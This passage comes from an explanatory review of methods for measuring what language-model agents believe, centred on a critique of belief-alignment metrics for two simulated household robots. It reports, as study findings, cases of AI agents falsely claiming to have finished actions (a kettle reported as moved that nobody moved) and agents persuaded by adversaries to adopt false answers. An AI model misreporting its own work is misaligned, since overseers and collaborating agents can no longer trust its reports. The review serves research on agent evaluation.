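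Chen and colleagues also measured how similar the agents' written answers were in meaning. In an investment game, the answers became more similar as groups grew, but judging by their logs, the agents seemed to be converging on keeping their money out of the common fund. The researchers warn that an agent's self-reports may not reflect the process that produces its decisions. It therefore seems safer to ask A and B where the kettle is than to ask whether they understand each other.

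### The same model in different software

An agent's answers also depend on the program that runs it, called the *harness*. In *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents*, Yi and Song (2027) kept the model, the coding task and the starting record the same and changed only the harness. For example, one harness passes the error from a failed command to the model, while another blocks risky commands before they run and reports only that it blocked them. Yi and Song then had the model forecast the state of the task, likely failures, constraints and the best next action several steps ahead, and scored how much the forecasts differed on a scale from 0 to 1.

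On eight small coding tasks, the forecasts under five modified harnesses differed from those under the plainest one by about 0.39 to 0.48. These figures probably exaggerate the effect, because part of the score seems to count almost any difference between recommended actions as complete disagreement. In a longer version of the experiment, the distance between recommended actions was always at its maximum of 1. When Yi and Song sorted the actions into six broad types, the recommendations differed in 28% of the pairs whose forecasts about the task's progress and failures were most alike, and in 59.5% of the pairs whose forecasts were least alike. The harness therefore appears to affect what the model would do, but the researchers didn't compare the forecasts with what would really have happened.

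Two agents that run in different software, as a four-legged robot and a humanoid might, could give different answers about the same house because one program summarizes its camera images and the other doesn't. For the same reason, a comparison between talking and silent teams should change only the message channel in the harness.

### Inferring beliefs from choices

If A needs the kettle and drives straight to the east bedroom, it presumably believes the kettle is there. Interpretationism, a school of philosophy, holds that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational, and that there is nothing more to having them.

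Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this idea into a test. They gave language models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment gave the higher result. For each case they used 16 different prompts. Some asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision or offered a bet. If the model has a belief about the case, a single number *z* between 0 and 1 should predict all 16 responses. For yes-or-no decisions, Smolin and Wilder assumed that

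logit Pr(*a*ⱼ = 1 | *z*) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(*z*)

where *a*ⱼ is the response to prompt *j* and logit(*z*) is ln(*z*/(1 − *z*)). Each prompt has its own α and β, which allow for a higher or lower threshold for saying yes, but *z* is the same for all the prompts about one case.

They estimated *z* from some of the responses and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. The probabilities given by capable models were also fairly good measures of *z*, which provides some support for private probes. These results cover only questions with two possible answers about a written case, which are very different from a robot's beliefs about a whole house.

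*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a test of whether an agent acts on the probabilities it states. Suppose A always gives a 50% chance that the kettle is in the kitchen, yet drives to the kitchen more often when the kettle really is there. Then A's actions contain information that its answers leave out, and 50% can't be the belief behind them. In symbols, if *P* is the belief that a rational agent acts on, its action *a* must be independent of the true state θ once we know *P*:

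*a* ⊥ θ | *P*

Conversely, agents can state a belief and not act on it. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) examines language models playing simple games with hidden information. At each decision, it compares the model's action with the best action given the belief the model has just stated. In situations where the model's action depended on the state of the game at all, agreement exceeded chance by 0.19 for a Qwen model and 0.17 for a Mistral model, but was slightly below chance for an OLMo model.

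To infer beliefs from choices, we have to know what the agent wants. If A drives to the kitchen, it might be going for the cup or for something else. Choices also reveal only the beliefs that affect them. If the robots have divided the rooms between them and A never needs the kettle, A's route doesn't show what A believes about the kettle. And an agent can choose well for reasons unrelated to its beliefs about the surroundings, as Chen and Chen's agent did when its observations were blanked out.

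### Decoding beliefs from activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A researcher with access to these can try to read a belief from them without asking the agent anything. The usual tool is a *linear probe*, a simple formula unrelated to private probes. To find out whether A's model represents the kettle as being in the kitchen, the researcher collects activations **h** from many runs, some with the kettle in the kitchen and some with it elsewhere. They then fit weights **w** and a constant *b* so that **w**·**h** + *b* is high in the first group and low in the second. If the formula also works on new runs, the activations contain information about where the kettle is.

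*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) is an early example, which trained linear probes on the model Mistral-7B to estimate what different agents believe. Later work asks whether models represent degrees of belief. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) gives a reason to expect that a linear formula would be enough. Let *b*(*s*) be the probability an agent gives to state *s*. The probability that its next observation will be *o* is then

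*P*(*o*) = Σₛ *b*(*s*) *P*(*o* | *s*)

If agent A believes there is a 70% chance that the kettle is in the kitchen, and would notice it there 90% of the time, then A should predict a 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% chance of seeing the kettle when it enters. This prediction is a weighted sum of the probabilities in A's belief. Language models learn by predicting what comes next, so if a model keeps such a belief in its activations, a linear probe should be able to recover it.

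*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tests ready-made language models on long sequences of symbols from 40 artificial processes, each with a hidden state that affects which symbols appear. Linear probes recovered the correct probabilities for the hidden state better than controls such as shuffled beliefs. In one process, however, the belief about the hidden state and the prediction of the next symbol are linearly equivalent, so linear probes cannot show which of them a model represents.

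In the games that Sobotka and colleagues studied, the hidden facts included an opponent's strategy and private cards. In four of five comparisons, linear probes recovered the hidden fact more accurately than the model stated it when asked. The researchers trained the probes on the true facts and defined a model's internal belief as the most accurate information that a linear probe can extract, so this result does not necessarily mean that the models knew more than they said. This method is also poorly suited to finding false beliefs. If B had misled A about the kettle's position, a probe might pick up traces of the real position from A's earlier observations, even while A was acting on B's message.

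Researchers disagree about how much a linear probe has to show before its output counts as a "belief". *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a model's internal states can store information without being knowledge. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria: the representation should be accurate, coherent (a claim and its denial shouldn't both come out as true), uniform across subjects, and used by the model in producing its output. A successful linear probe establishes only that the representation is accurate.

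The criterion of use requires a causal account. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) proposes one for models reading stories about characters with different beliefs. The hypothesis is that the model marks each character, object and state by order of appearance, links them into triples, and looks up the right triple to answer a question. The study then tests whether the model's internal representations match the variables in this account.

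A linear probe may also work differently in different contexts, which is a particular problem for research on dialogue. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to separate true from false answers in Google's Gemma 3 models. They then had the model process a conversation in which an AI claims to be conscious, or one in which it talks about the power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The probes still mostly worked on general science questions, but on questions about the topic of the conversation they reversed, classifying false answers as true. The researchers suggest that the model was playing a role and hadn't changed what it knew. Whatever the explanation, a linear probe trained on robots that haven't communicated could misread the same robots after a long conversation,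 and a study of belief alignment needs to compare the robots in those two conditions.

Decoding also requires access to a model's activations. Companies that sell closed models generally don't provide this, so most published results come from smaller open models.

### Told, believed and acted on

An agent doesn't always believe what it is told, and how often it does varies between models. In Huang and colleagues' study, HY3 and GPT-OSS-120B both answered 85% of one set of questions correctly before any discussion. After 16 rounds with three adversaries, HY3 agents ended with the false answer to 25% of the questions they had originally answered correctly, and GPT-OSS-120B agents to 80%. The two groups heard similar arguments, so a log of what the adversaries told them would not have predicted the difference.

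Agents also fail to use information they have. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied a model that had to collect a key and reach a goal on a small grid, with the whole grid in its prompt. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and moved that way regardless. To measure this kind of failure more generally, they define the gap between belief and action as

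*R* = max over *a*′ of E[*g*(*T*(*s*, *a*′))] − E[*g*(*T*(*s*, *a*))]

Here *a* is the action the model took, *T*(*s*, *a*) is the state it leads to from *s*, and *g* is the value the model assigns to that state. E averages over the states the model might be in, as decoded by linear probes. *R* is zero if no other action would have been better given the decoded belief.

Over 3,194 decisions, *R* averaged 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 when it could reason first. The model's decoded belief about its own position became less precise after reasoning, so Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning brought the actions closer to the beliefs without making the beliefs more precise. The exact size of the drop in *R* is uncertain because they had to infer *g* from the model's choices, and the inferred *g* predicted only 29.2% of new actions before reasoning and 45.2% after it, with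 four actions to choose from. Part of the drop may come from a better estimate of what the model valued.

Sobotka and colleagues found a similar gap in games with two possible moves. Choosing the best move given the decoded belief about the opponent would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. This belief mostly reflected how often the opponent had made each move, which could also be counted from the history in the prompt. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the models failed to use available information than that they had formed a belief and ignored it. One cause was a bias towards whichever move was labelled "A". With a newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, the gap largely disappeared in games with two moves but returned in games with three.

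Because each method misses something, a researcher can learn more by using several on the same agent. Suppose the kettle is in the east bedroom, and A now has to fetch it:

| A's log | A's private answer | Where A goes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| east bedroom | east bedroom | east bedroom | A's model took in B's message and used it |
| east bedroom | "I don't know" | from room to room | A's model ignored or lost the message |
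| east bedroom | east bedroom | kitchen | A's model had the information but didn't use it |
| no entry | kitchen | kitchen | A's model guessed |

The third row could also mean that A went to the kitchen for something else first. The researcher can check by restarting a copy of A from the same moment with the kettle as its only task.

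## Measuring the overlap between two agents' beliefs

The simplest way to compare two robots' beliefs about what is in a house is to list each robot's beliefs and count the entries the lists share. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür based their measures of belief alignment on such counts, using software logs as the record of belief. They added a message channel to the PARTNR household tasks and ran pairs of language-model agents with and without it. By their measures, talking made the agents' beliefs less alike, because neither agent had seen most of the things they mentioned. This result depends heavily on how the logs treat messages.

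### Two robots and a message channel

The agents control a four-legged robot and a humanoid in a simulated house. Each agent's program writes that agent's private world graph into the prompt as text. The simulator carries out every action without motor errors, so a failed task points to bad planning.

Only the humanoid can change an object's state, which is supposed to make the robots need each other. On their conference poster, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür make a weaker claim than in the paper, that neither robot can solve "many tasks" alone. Results from the original benchmark, PARTNR, cast doubt even on that. Chang and colleagues found that a single Llama 3.1 70B agent succeeded in 73% of tasks, the same share as two agents planning separately, and needed 24% fewer steps. People succeeded in 93% of tasks, both alone and in pairs.

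The original benchmark also hides less from its planners, which start with every room and piece of furniture on record and only have to find the movable objects. Its software updates the world graph with what both robots see. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür made the graphs private. If any of the original sharing remained in their code, the robots' records would match more closely even if the robots sent no messages.

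In the synchronous-costed condition (SC), a robot gives up a physical action to send a message. In the asynchronous cost-free condition (ACF), the model can attach a message to any action, and the program adds the partner's messages to the next prompt. Two more conditions, SC* and ACF*, use a prompt that encourages more messages, and the fifth is a silent baseline. The paper describes the plain ACF prompt inconsistently, once as asking for few messages and once as encouraging them, so differences between SC and ACF may reflect the prompt as well as whether messages replace actions.

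The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in all five conditions, but Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large in only three. All three models are now several generations old. The researchers fixed a set of 100 tasks in advance and allowed up to 10,000 simulator steps for each. The poster gives the limit as 2,000 steps, but one published episode lasted 6,869.

### From lists to numbers

Let *V*₁ and *V*₂ be the observation sets of robots A and B. Observation convergence is the number of things both have seen, divided by the number that at least one has seen:

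OC = |*V*₁ ∩ *V*₂| / |*V*₁ ∪ *V*₂|

Statisticians call this ratio Jaccard similarity. It runs from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. In the tidy house, A and B have each seen four objects at the start, and only the book is on both lists, so OC is 1/7, or 0.14.

If μ(*m*) is the set of things named in message *m*, then A's belief set is

*B*₁ = *V*₁ ∪ μ(*m*) for every message *m* that A has received

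and *B*₂ is the same for robot B. Belief convergence applies the earlier ratio to these larger sets, and the alignment gap is the difference:

BC = |*B*₁ ∩ *B*₂| / |*B*₁ ∪ *B*₂|

Alignment gap = BC − OC

Suppose A tells B about the cup, plate and lamp. B's belief set now contains all seven objects, including the four in A's set, so BC is 4/7. If A then mentions a clock and a radio that neither robot has seen, B's set grows to nine while A's stays at four, and BC falls to 4/9.

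| What A has mentioned | OC | BC | Alignment gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/7 = 0.14 | 1/7 = 0.14 | 0 |
| cup, plate, lamp | 1/7 = 0.14 | 4/7 = 0.57 | 0.43 |
| cup, plate, lamp, clock, radio | 1/7 = 0.14 | 4/9 = 0.44 | 0.30 |

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür also calculate a grounded gap, which excludes mentions of things that neither the sender nor the receiver had seen. In the last row, the grounded gap would still be 0.43.

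Their measure of duplicated effort is separate from these sets. Let *D* be the steps at which both agents choose a new action, and let α₁(*t*) and α₂(*t*) be their choices at step *t*, each consisting of an action and its target. Then

Conflict rate = |{*t* ∈ *D* : α₁(*t*) = α₂(*t*)}| / |*D*|

If both robots decide to pick up the cup at the same moment, that is a conflict. If A decides to pick up the cup and B decides to rearrange it, they will get in each other's way, but the formula doesn't count that as a conflict.

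### Less conflict and less success

These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Condition | Success rate | Average share of task completed | Conflict rate | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 70.6% | 75.5% | 94.1% | 0 |
| SC | 52.9% | 71.6% | 1.5% | 3.76 |
| SC* | 47.1% | 61.5% | 0% | 4.18 |
| ACF | 41.2% | 52.0% | 22.4% | 13.35 |
| ACF* | 39.2% | 41.0% | 1.4% | 19.15 |

When two silent agents chose at the same moment, they almost always chose the same thing, as one might expect from two copies of one model with the same instructions. This almost stopped when the agents could send messages. Part of the drop in SC may come from the formula itself, because an agent that sends a message can't match a partner that picks up a cup. But in ACF, messages don't replace actions and the conflict rate still fell by 72 points, so the messages evidently did lead the robots to choose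 differently.

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür expected that talking might reduce success because it used up actions. The ACF results count against this explanation, since the success rate was even lower when messages did not use up actions. However, the prompts also differed, so the comparison is weaker than it looks.

The other two models showed the same pattern to different degrees. The next table gives the change from silent agents to SC, in percentage points.

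| Model | Success rate | Share of task completed | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −17.7 | −3.9 | −92.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −36.8 | −33.1 | −60.2 |
| Mistral Large | −5.0 | −1.2 | −40.5 |

It is unclear how many tasks these figures cover. The researchers say they dropped 20 of the 100 tasks because those never reached an end in at least one of the talking conditions, which leaves 80. A success rate over 80 tasks must be a multiple of 1.25 percentage points. Of Sonnet's five rates, only 41.2% could be one (33/80), and Haiku's loss of 36.8 points doesn't fit 80 tasks either. All five of Sonnet's rates fit a sample of 51 tasks, with 36, 27, 24, 21 and 20 successes.

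The sample size matters most for Mistral Large. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür report a statistically significant loss of success for every model, with *p* < 0.01, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Mistral Large's loss of 5.0 points over 80 tasks is a net loss of four tasks. At its most one-sided, this would mean that the talking agents failed four tasks that the silent agents completed, and the reverse never happened. Two equally good teams that differed on four tasks would produce a split that one-sided one time in eight. So unless the sample was much larger than stated, talking may not have reduced Mistral Large's success rate. The losses for Sonnet and Haiku are too large to dismiss as chance.

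### Most mentions were of things neither robot had seen

To find mentions, the researchers' program searches each message for the simulator's identifiers, such as `toy_pineapple_0`. It then sorts the mentions by who had seen the thing at the time:

| Who had seen the thing mentioned | SC | ACF |
|---|---|---|
| both robots | 110 | 95 |
| only the sender | 59 | 31 |
| only the receiver | 5 | 4 |
| neither robot | 337 | 245 |
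| all mentions | 511 | 375 |

About two thirds of the mentions in each column are ungrounded, with a range of 60% to 69% across conditions. Only 12% of mentions in SC and 8% in ACF were of something the sender had seen and the receiver hadn't. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's two other measures of how informative messages are, information novelty and belief-sensitive messaging, also use these observation sets.

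The overlap at the end of each episode was as follows:

| Measure | Silent | SC | SC* | ACF | ACF* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| BC | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Alignment gap | 0 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Grounded gap | 0 | +0.19 | +0.17 | +0.06 | +0.12 |

Some of the printed gaps are unreliable. Subtracting OC from BC gives −0.12 for ACF* instead of the printed −0.07, and the paper's text gives −0.10 for SC*. These discrepancies don't change the signs; the alignment gap is negative wherever the robots talked, and the grounded gap is positive. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür conclude that grounded dialogue brings beliefs closer together, but that hallucinated references (to things the language model made up) cancel the gain.

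### Both signs follow from the bookkeeping

Suppose the robots have seen *N* things between them, and both have seen *n* of these. Their messages pass on *g* things that only the sender had seen, and one robot or the other names *u* things that neither has seen. Then

BC = (*n* + *g*) / (*N* + *u*)

Without ungrounded mentions, *u* is 0 and BC can't be lower than OC, which is *n*/*N*. The grounded gap therefore can't be negative, and a single useful mention makes it positive. It was positive in all four talking conditions, but that was certain in advance if the robots told each other anything new, so only the size of the gap is a finding.

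Ungrounded mentions can only lower BC in this formula. The alignment gap turns negative when *u*/*g* is greater than *N*/*n*, which is 1/OC. In SC, where OC is 0.67, this happens when there are more than about 1.5 ungrounded names for every useful one.

The reason is that the objects an agent mentions aren't added to its own belief set. When A mentions the clock and the radio, only B's set grows, as if A didn't believe in them itself. But A's prompt includes its own earlier messages, so an invented clock can influence A's next decision as easily as B's. If A's set includes the objects A has mentioned, it contains six objects, all of them in B's set of nine. BC is then 6/9, or 0.67, and the alignment gap is 0.52.

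| How the log treats the clock and the radio | BC | Alignment gap |
|---|---|---|
| leaves them out | 4/7 = 0.57 | 0.43 |
| adds them to B's set only | 4/9 = 0.44 | 0.30 |
| adds them to both sets | 6/9 = 0.67 | 0.52 |

So the same two false objects lower the overlap under one convention and raise it under another. Even under the study's own convention, false objects lower the overlap while only one robot has mentioned them and raise it once the other repeats them. If B replies "I'll look for the clock and the radio" and uses their identifiers, A receives a message that mentions them, so they enter A's belief set too and BC rises to 6/9.

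Neither convention is obviously wrong. A researcher who wants to know whether the robots now believe the same things should probably count the sender's claims, since both robots may act on them. The study's convention penalizes false content more often, but it does so by treating a false belief that both robots share as a disagreement. Comparing each robot's list directly with the real contents of the house would separate false beliefs from disagreements.

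The effect of ungrounded mentions also depends on how many things the sets contain. In SC, the grounded gap implies an overlap of 0.67 + 0.19 = 0.86 without ungrounded mentions, compared with 0.51 when they count. If we treat these averages as a single typical task, *u* has to be about 70% of *N*. There were 337 ungrounded mentions over at least 51 tasks, or fewer than seven per task, so *N* can be no more than about ten. A furnished house contains far more rooms, furniture and objects than that, so the sets apparently leave out most of the house. With sets this small, a few ungrounded mentions can lower the score considerably. If both sets had hundreds of items in common, the same messages would hardly have changed it.

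### What "neither" includes

The study uses "hallucinated or forecasted" to describe mentions of things that neither robot had seen. These include both invented objects, such as a clock that doesn't exist, and real objects that the instructions name but neither robot has found yet. If the task is to bring the lamp to the hall, both robots know of a lamp from the first step, so a message about who should look for it is sensible. The paper's formal definition restricts mentions to things that exist in the simulated house, which would exclude invented objects, although a search for identifiers could still pick up an invented identifier.

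Episode 771, which Dongre and Hakkani-Tür present as an example of dialogue working well, shows how mixed the class is. The robots had to put a toy pineapple next to some toy food and then move both to the kitchen shelves. The silent pair met a third of the requirements, and the talking pair in SC met all of them. At step 2,403, the four-legged robot proposed to place the pineapple on the kitchen counter first and asked the humanoid to wait. The humanoid agreed. At step 2,724, the four-legged robot reported that the pineapple was on `counter_68` in `kitchen_1` and gave the exact action for placing `toy_food_1` beside it. Three steps later, it announced that both toys were in place and that the second stage could begin.

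The program found four identifiers in the robot's first report and classed two as things neither robot had seen. It found three in the second report and classed one as unseen. Only `kitchen_1` is missing from the second report, so the kitchen was one of the unseen things unless another identifier changed class within three steps. But the robot had just put a pineapple down in the kitchen, so the log had apparently missed it. The other unseen thing was probably `toy_food_1`, because the robot had handled the pineapple and used the counter. If so, either the log had missed the toy food too, or the robot reported that the toy food was in place without having seen it.

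One case is a real room that seems to be missing from the log, and the other is an object mentioned in the instructions, so neither looks invented. Three of the seven identifiers in these two reports still count as ungrounded, and each enters the humanoid's belief set but not the robot's. The 60–69% figure is therefore an upper limit on how often the robots named things that did not exist, at least among mentions with identifiers.

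The table of overlaps gives one reason to think that many of the names were worse than premature. It describes the end of the episode, whereas the program classifies a mention when the robot sends the message. Once either robot has seen the lamp, an earlier mention of it no longer lowers BC relative to OC, and can raise BC if the sender finds it. The negative gaps must therefore come from names of things that neither robot had on record by the end. Some of these may be missing because the log is incomplete, as with the kitchen, but planning ahead does not fully explain why an agent would talk through a whole task about things nobody finds.

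The program also misses mentions that don't use identifiers. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür had GPT-4.1-mini read 60 messages and list everything they referred to, including phrases like "the lamp". It found 206 mentions where the program had found 63, and 168 of them were of things neither robot had seen. The two methods differed most for free messages:

| | Mentions found by the program | Mentions found by GPT-4.1-mini | Share the program caught |
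|---|---|---|---|
| SC | 40 | 55 | 73% |
| ACF | 23 | 151 | 15% |

This explains why the robots seem to have mentioned fewer things in ACF than in SC, even though they sent three and a half times as many messages. It also means the BC figures for ACF are based on a small part of what the robots told each other, and comparing the gaps in SC and ACF provides little evidence about which way of communicating is better.

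The researchers take the check as a sign that they understated the number of hallucinations, but their own description of the extra mentions is partly evidence against this. They write that the additional ACF references are largely to things expected from the instructions, and a robot that mentions "the lamp" in a task about a lamp hasn't made anything up. Measuring how much of the class is invention would require checking each name against the instructions and the simulator's record of everything in the house.

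### The highest overlap came without messages

Adding the grounded gap to OC gives the talking agents credit for everything useful they said and ignores everything ungrounded. Their scores are then 0.86 in SC, 0.89 in SC*, 0.71 in ACF and 0.87 in ACF*, all below the silent team's 0.92.

The conflict rate suggests that the silent agents' overlap was high because they wasted effort. They kept choosing the same action on the same target, so they went to the same places and saw the same things. When robots use messages to go to different rooms, OC falls, as Dongre and Hakkani-Tür themselves point out, and only a thorough exchange of reports can bring BC back up. Ranking these teams by overlap would therefore put the silent team first.

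The alignment gap is supposed to correct for this by subtracting what the robots saw for themselves. But it subtracts the OC of the same run, which the messages have already changed. The gap also changes as the robots explore, even if they send no more messages. Suppose A has told B about the cup, plate, lamp, clock and radio, and both robots then silently search the house until each has seen all seven real objects. OC rises from 1/7 to 1. A's belief set now has seven entries and B's has nine, so BC rises from 4/9 to 7/9. The alignment gap falls from +0.30 to −0.22 because B has now seen the real objects A told it about, while the clock and the radio remain in B's belief set.

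Sonnet's alignment gap in SC followed this kind of path, from positive early in the episodes to −0.15 by the end. The researchers attribute the fall to a build-up of hallucinated content. That may be part of the cause, but ordinary exploration would also lower the gap, even if the messages never got worse. Measuring the gap halfway through, while the robots still depend on each other's reports, would be a fairer test of what the messages contributed.

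### Names without places

The overlap measures use only the names in the world graphs and ignore the places and states recorded with them. If A believes the kettle is in the kitchen and B believes it is in the bedroom, both belief sets contain the kettle, so the formula counts a match. For robots whose job is to move things around, this leaves out most of what they need to agree about. In Episode 771, for example, the pineapple's entry in the belief sets stayed the same after the robot carried it to the counter.

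A stricter version could compare pairs of an object and its place. Suppose both robots know of all seven objects, but B has moved the kettle and the toy without A noticing. The overlap of names is 7/7. Five of the pairs match, while the kettle and the toy are each paired with two places, which makes nine distinct pairs and an overlap of 5/9, or 0.56. The world graphs contain the information needed to compare what each robot has seen. Comparing messages is harder because a program would have to work out from the text which place goes with which object.

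Belief sets also never shrink. If B tells A that there is no clock on the hall shelf and uses the clock's identifier, the program adds the clock to A's belief set, just as it would if B had said there was one. A robot that corrects its partner's mistake therefore cannot undo the mistake's effect on the score. In Episode 315, from the ACF runs, both robots came to treat a kettle as delivered though nobody had moved it. They were wrong about the kettle's location and mostly called it "the kettle" without an identifier, so the belief sets would contain little trace of the mistake.

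### The same tasks with other models

No one appears to have published measurements of OC and BC with newer models. Zhou and colleagues came closest to replicating the test of how dialogue affects success. They separately added a talk action to PARTNR and tested four open models. One of their comparison designs, CommPARTNR, resembles SC because the model chooses at each step between sending a message and doing something else. The agents in this comparison had no extra training.

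| Model | Success when silent | Success when able to talk | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 49% | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73% | 70% | 1.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59% | 60% | 0.9 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 64% | 70% | 1.2 |

The benchmark has 1,000 validation tasks, so the differences for the larger Llama model and Gemma could be noise. Talking clearly lowered the smaller Llama model's success rate and probably raised Qwen's. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the small model's limited ability to use the talk action. The small model also sent the most messages, about as many as Sonnet did in SC, but four models are too few to establish a pattern. These results do rule out the claim that dialogue lowers success on PARTNR tasks in general.

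Another of their designs, based on an earlier system called RoCo, lets the agents talk for three rounds at the start and then switches the channel off. At that point the robots have found few objects, so they can agree on a plan but have almost nothing to report. With Qwen, these teams succeeded in 69% of tasks, about the same as teams that could talk throughout. Qwen's gain from dialogue may therefore come more from agreeing early on who does what than from exchanging findings, but confirming this would require a record of the agents' beliefs.

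## Agreement and accuracy

If both robots have a nonexistent clock on record, their records match and both are wrong. "Shared world model" therefore covers two separate quantities: belief alignment between the robots, and accuracy, which is how closely their beliefs match the house. A team can be high or low on either. Suppose the kettle is in the east bedroom:

| | Beliefs are true | Beliefs are false |
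|---|---|---|
| Robots agree | Both place the kettle in the east bedroom. | Both place the kettle in the kitchen. |
| Robots differ | A knows where the cup, plate and lamp are. B knows where the kettle, toy and vase are. | A places the kettle in the kitchen and B places it in the hall. |

Two robots that give different answers to the same question can't both be right, but they can both be accurate while knowing about different things, as they do after dividing the rooms between them.

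When both robots answer every question, their accuracy limits how much they can disagree. If each gets nine out of ten locations right, they can differ on at most two, because at least one of them must be wrong wherever they differ. Agreement does not limit error in this way, since the robots could give the same ten wrong answers. But measuring accuracy requires a record of where things really are. A simulator provides one, while in a real house a researcher may only be able to compare the robots' answers with each other.

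### The kettle nobody moved

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür give an example of agreement on something false. In Episode 315 of their household experiment, the robots had to move an electric kettle, a lamp and a backpack to the entryway, in that order, and then put all three on a chair in the dining room. Messages were free. The paper prints 12 of the 34 messages, which tell this story:

- **Step 1.** The four-legged robot reports that it has moved the kettle to the entryway, which is false. The humanoid reports that it can't find the kettle in the kitchen and will look in other rooms.
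- **Step 2.** The humanoid confirms that the kettle is done and turns to the lamp. Meanwhile, the four-legged robot reports that it could not move the kettle because it doesn't know where the kettle is.
- **Step 3.** The humanoid "corrects" its partner: the first stage is already complete.
- **Step 5.** The four-legged robot accepts the correction and starts looking for the lamp.
- **Step 8.** Both report that they can't find the lamp and suggest skipping it.
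- **Steps 12 and 13.** The four-legged robot skips the backpack too. It reports that the entryway contains only the kettle "that was moved there in Phase 1".
- **Steps 405 and 764.** The humanoid reports that it has picked up the kettle in the entryway, and later that it is placing the kettle on a chair.

The robots used up their steps without meeting any of the task's requirements and scored 0, while the silent pair scored 0.833 on the same task.

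The humanoid had some reason to confirm, since it would also have found the kitchen empty if its partner had already taken the kettle. The exchange between steps 2 and 5 is more worrying, because the four-legged robot had correct information from its own failed attempt and reported it, but abandoned it when its partner disagreed. Huang and colleagues' agents also came to accept false claims in private, though those claims were about trivia.

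The kettle probably doesn't explain the whole loss. If the checker had separate requirements for each of the three objects reaching the entryway and reaching the chair, there were six, and the silent pair's score of 0.833 means it met five. At most two of those five concerned the kettle, so the silent pair must have met at least three of the four for the lamp and backpack. The talking pair's agreement that these two objects could not be found would then have lowered its score more than its belief about the kettle did. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür also write that the simulator contained no electric kettle at any step, which is hard to reconcile with the silent pair meeting five of six requirements.

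Something similar happened in several runs where messages used up actions. One robot declared a stage complete, the other confirmed it, and both stopped with the task unfinished, while silent pairs went on to complete the remaining parts. The paper doesn't report how many runs ended this way, so it is unclear how much of the overall drop in success they explain.

### When beliefs come in degrees

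A record either puts the cup in the kitchen or it doesn't, but an agent can also be 80% sure the cup is there. Suppose the cup could be in the kitchen, the hall or the bedroom, and a researcher gets each robot's probabilities for the three places, for example by asking each robot in private. Robot A gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and robot B gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

*Jensen–Shannon divergence* measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities are. Let *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ be the probabilities A and B give to place *i*, and let *m*ᵢ = (*p*ᵢ + *q*ᵢ)/2 be their average. Then

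JSD = ½ Σ *p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *q*ᵢ log₂(*q*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ)

Each sum measures how far one robot's beliefs are from the average of the two. JSD is 0 if the robots give identical probabilities and 1 if they have no possible place in common. Here the averages are 0.75, 0.15 and 0.1. The first sum is

0.8 log₂(0.8/0.75) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.15) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.1) = 0.016

The second sum comes to 0.013 in the same way, so JSD is about 0.015. The robots agree almost completely.

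The *logarithmic score* measures accuracy. If the cup is really in place *x*, A's score is

*S* = log₂ *p*ₓ

The best possible score is 0, for an agent that was certain of the right place. The lower the probability an agent gave that place, the more negative its score. An agent maximizes its expected score by stating the probabilities it really holds. If the cup is in the kitchen, A scores log₂ 0.8 = −0.32 and B scores log₂ 0.7 = −0.51. If the cup is in the bedroom, both score log₂ 0.1 = −3.32.

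| A's probabilities (kitchen, hall, bedroom) | B's probabilities | Where the cup is | JSD | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | kitchen | 0.015 | −0.32 | −0.51 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | bedroom | 0.015 | −3.32 | −3.32 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | kitchen | 0.447 | −0.32 | −3.32 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | any of the three | 0 | −1.58 | −1.58 |

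Moving the cup from the kitchen to the bedroom changes both scores but not JSD, because JSD doesn't depend on the cup's real location. Two robots that know nothing about where the cup is agree perfectly, and they score better than two that are confidently wrong.

A researcher could cover a whole house by averaging each measure over all the objects. But if an agent gives an object's true place a probability of 0, its score for that object is minus infinity, and so is the average. The researcher therefore has to set a minimum probability, such as 0.01, which determines how large the penalty is for ruling out the true place.

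### Networks that agreed with each other but not with the pictures

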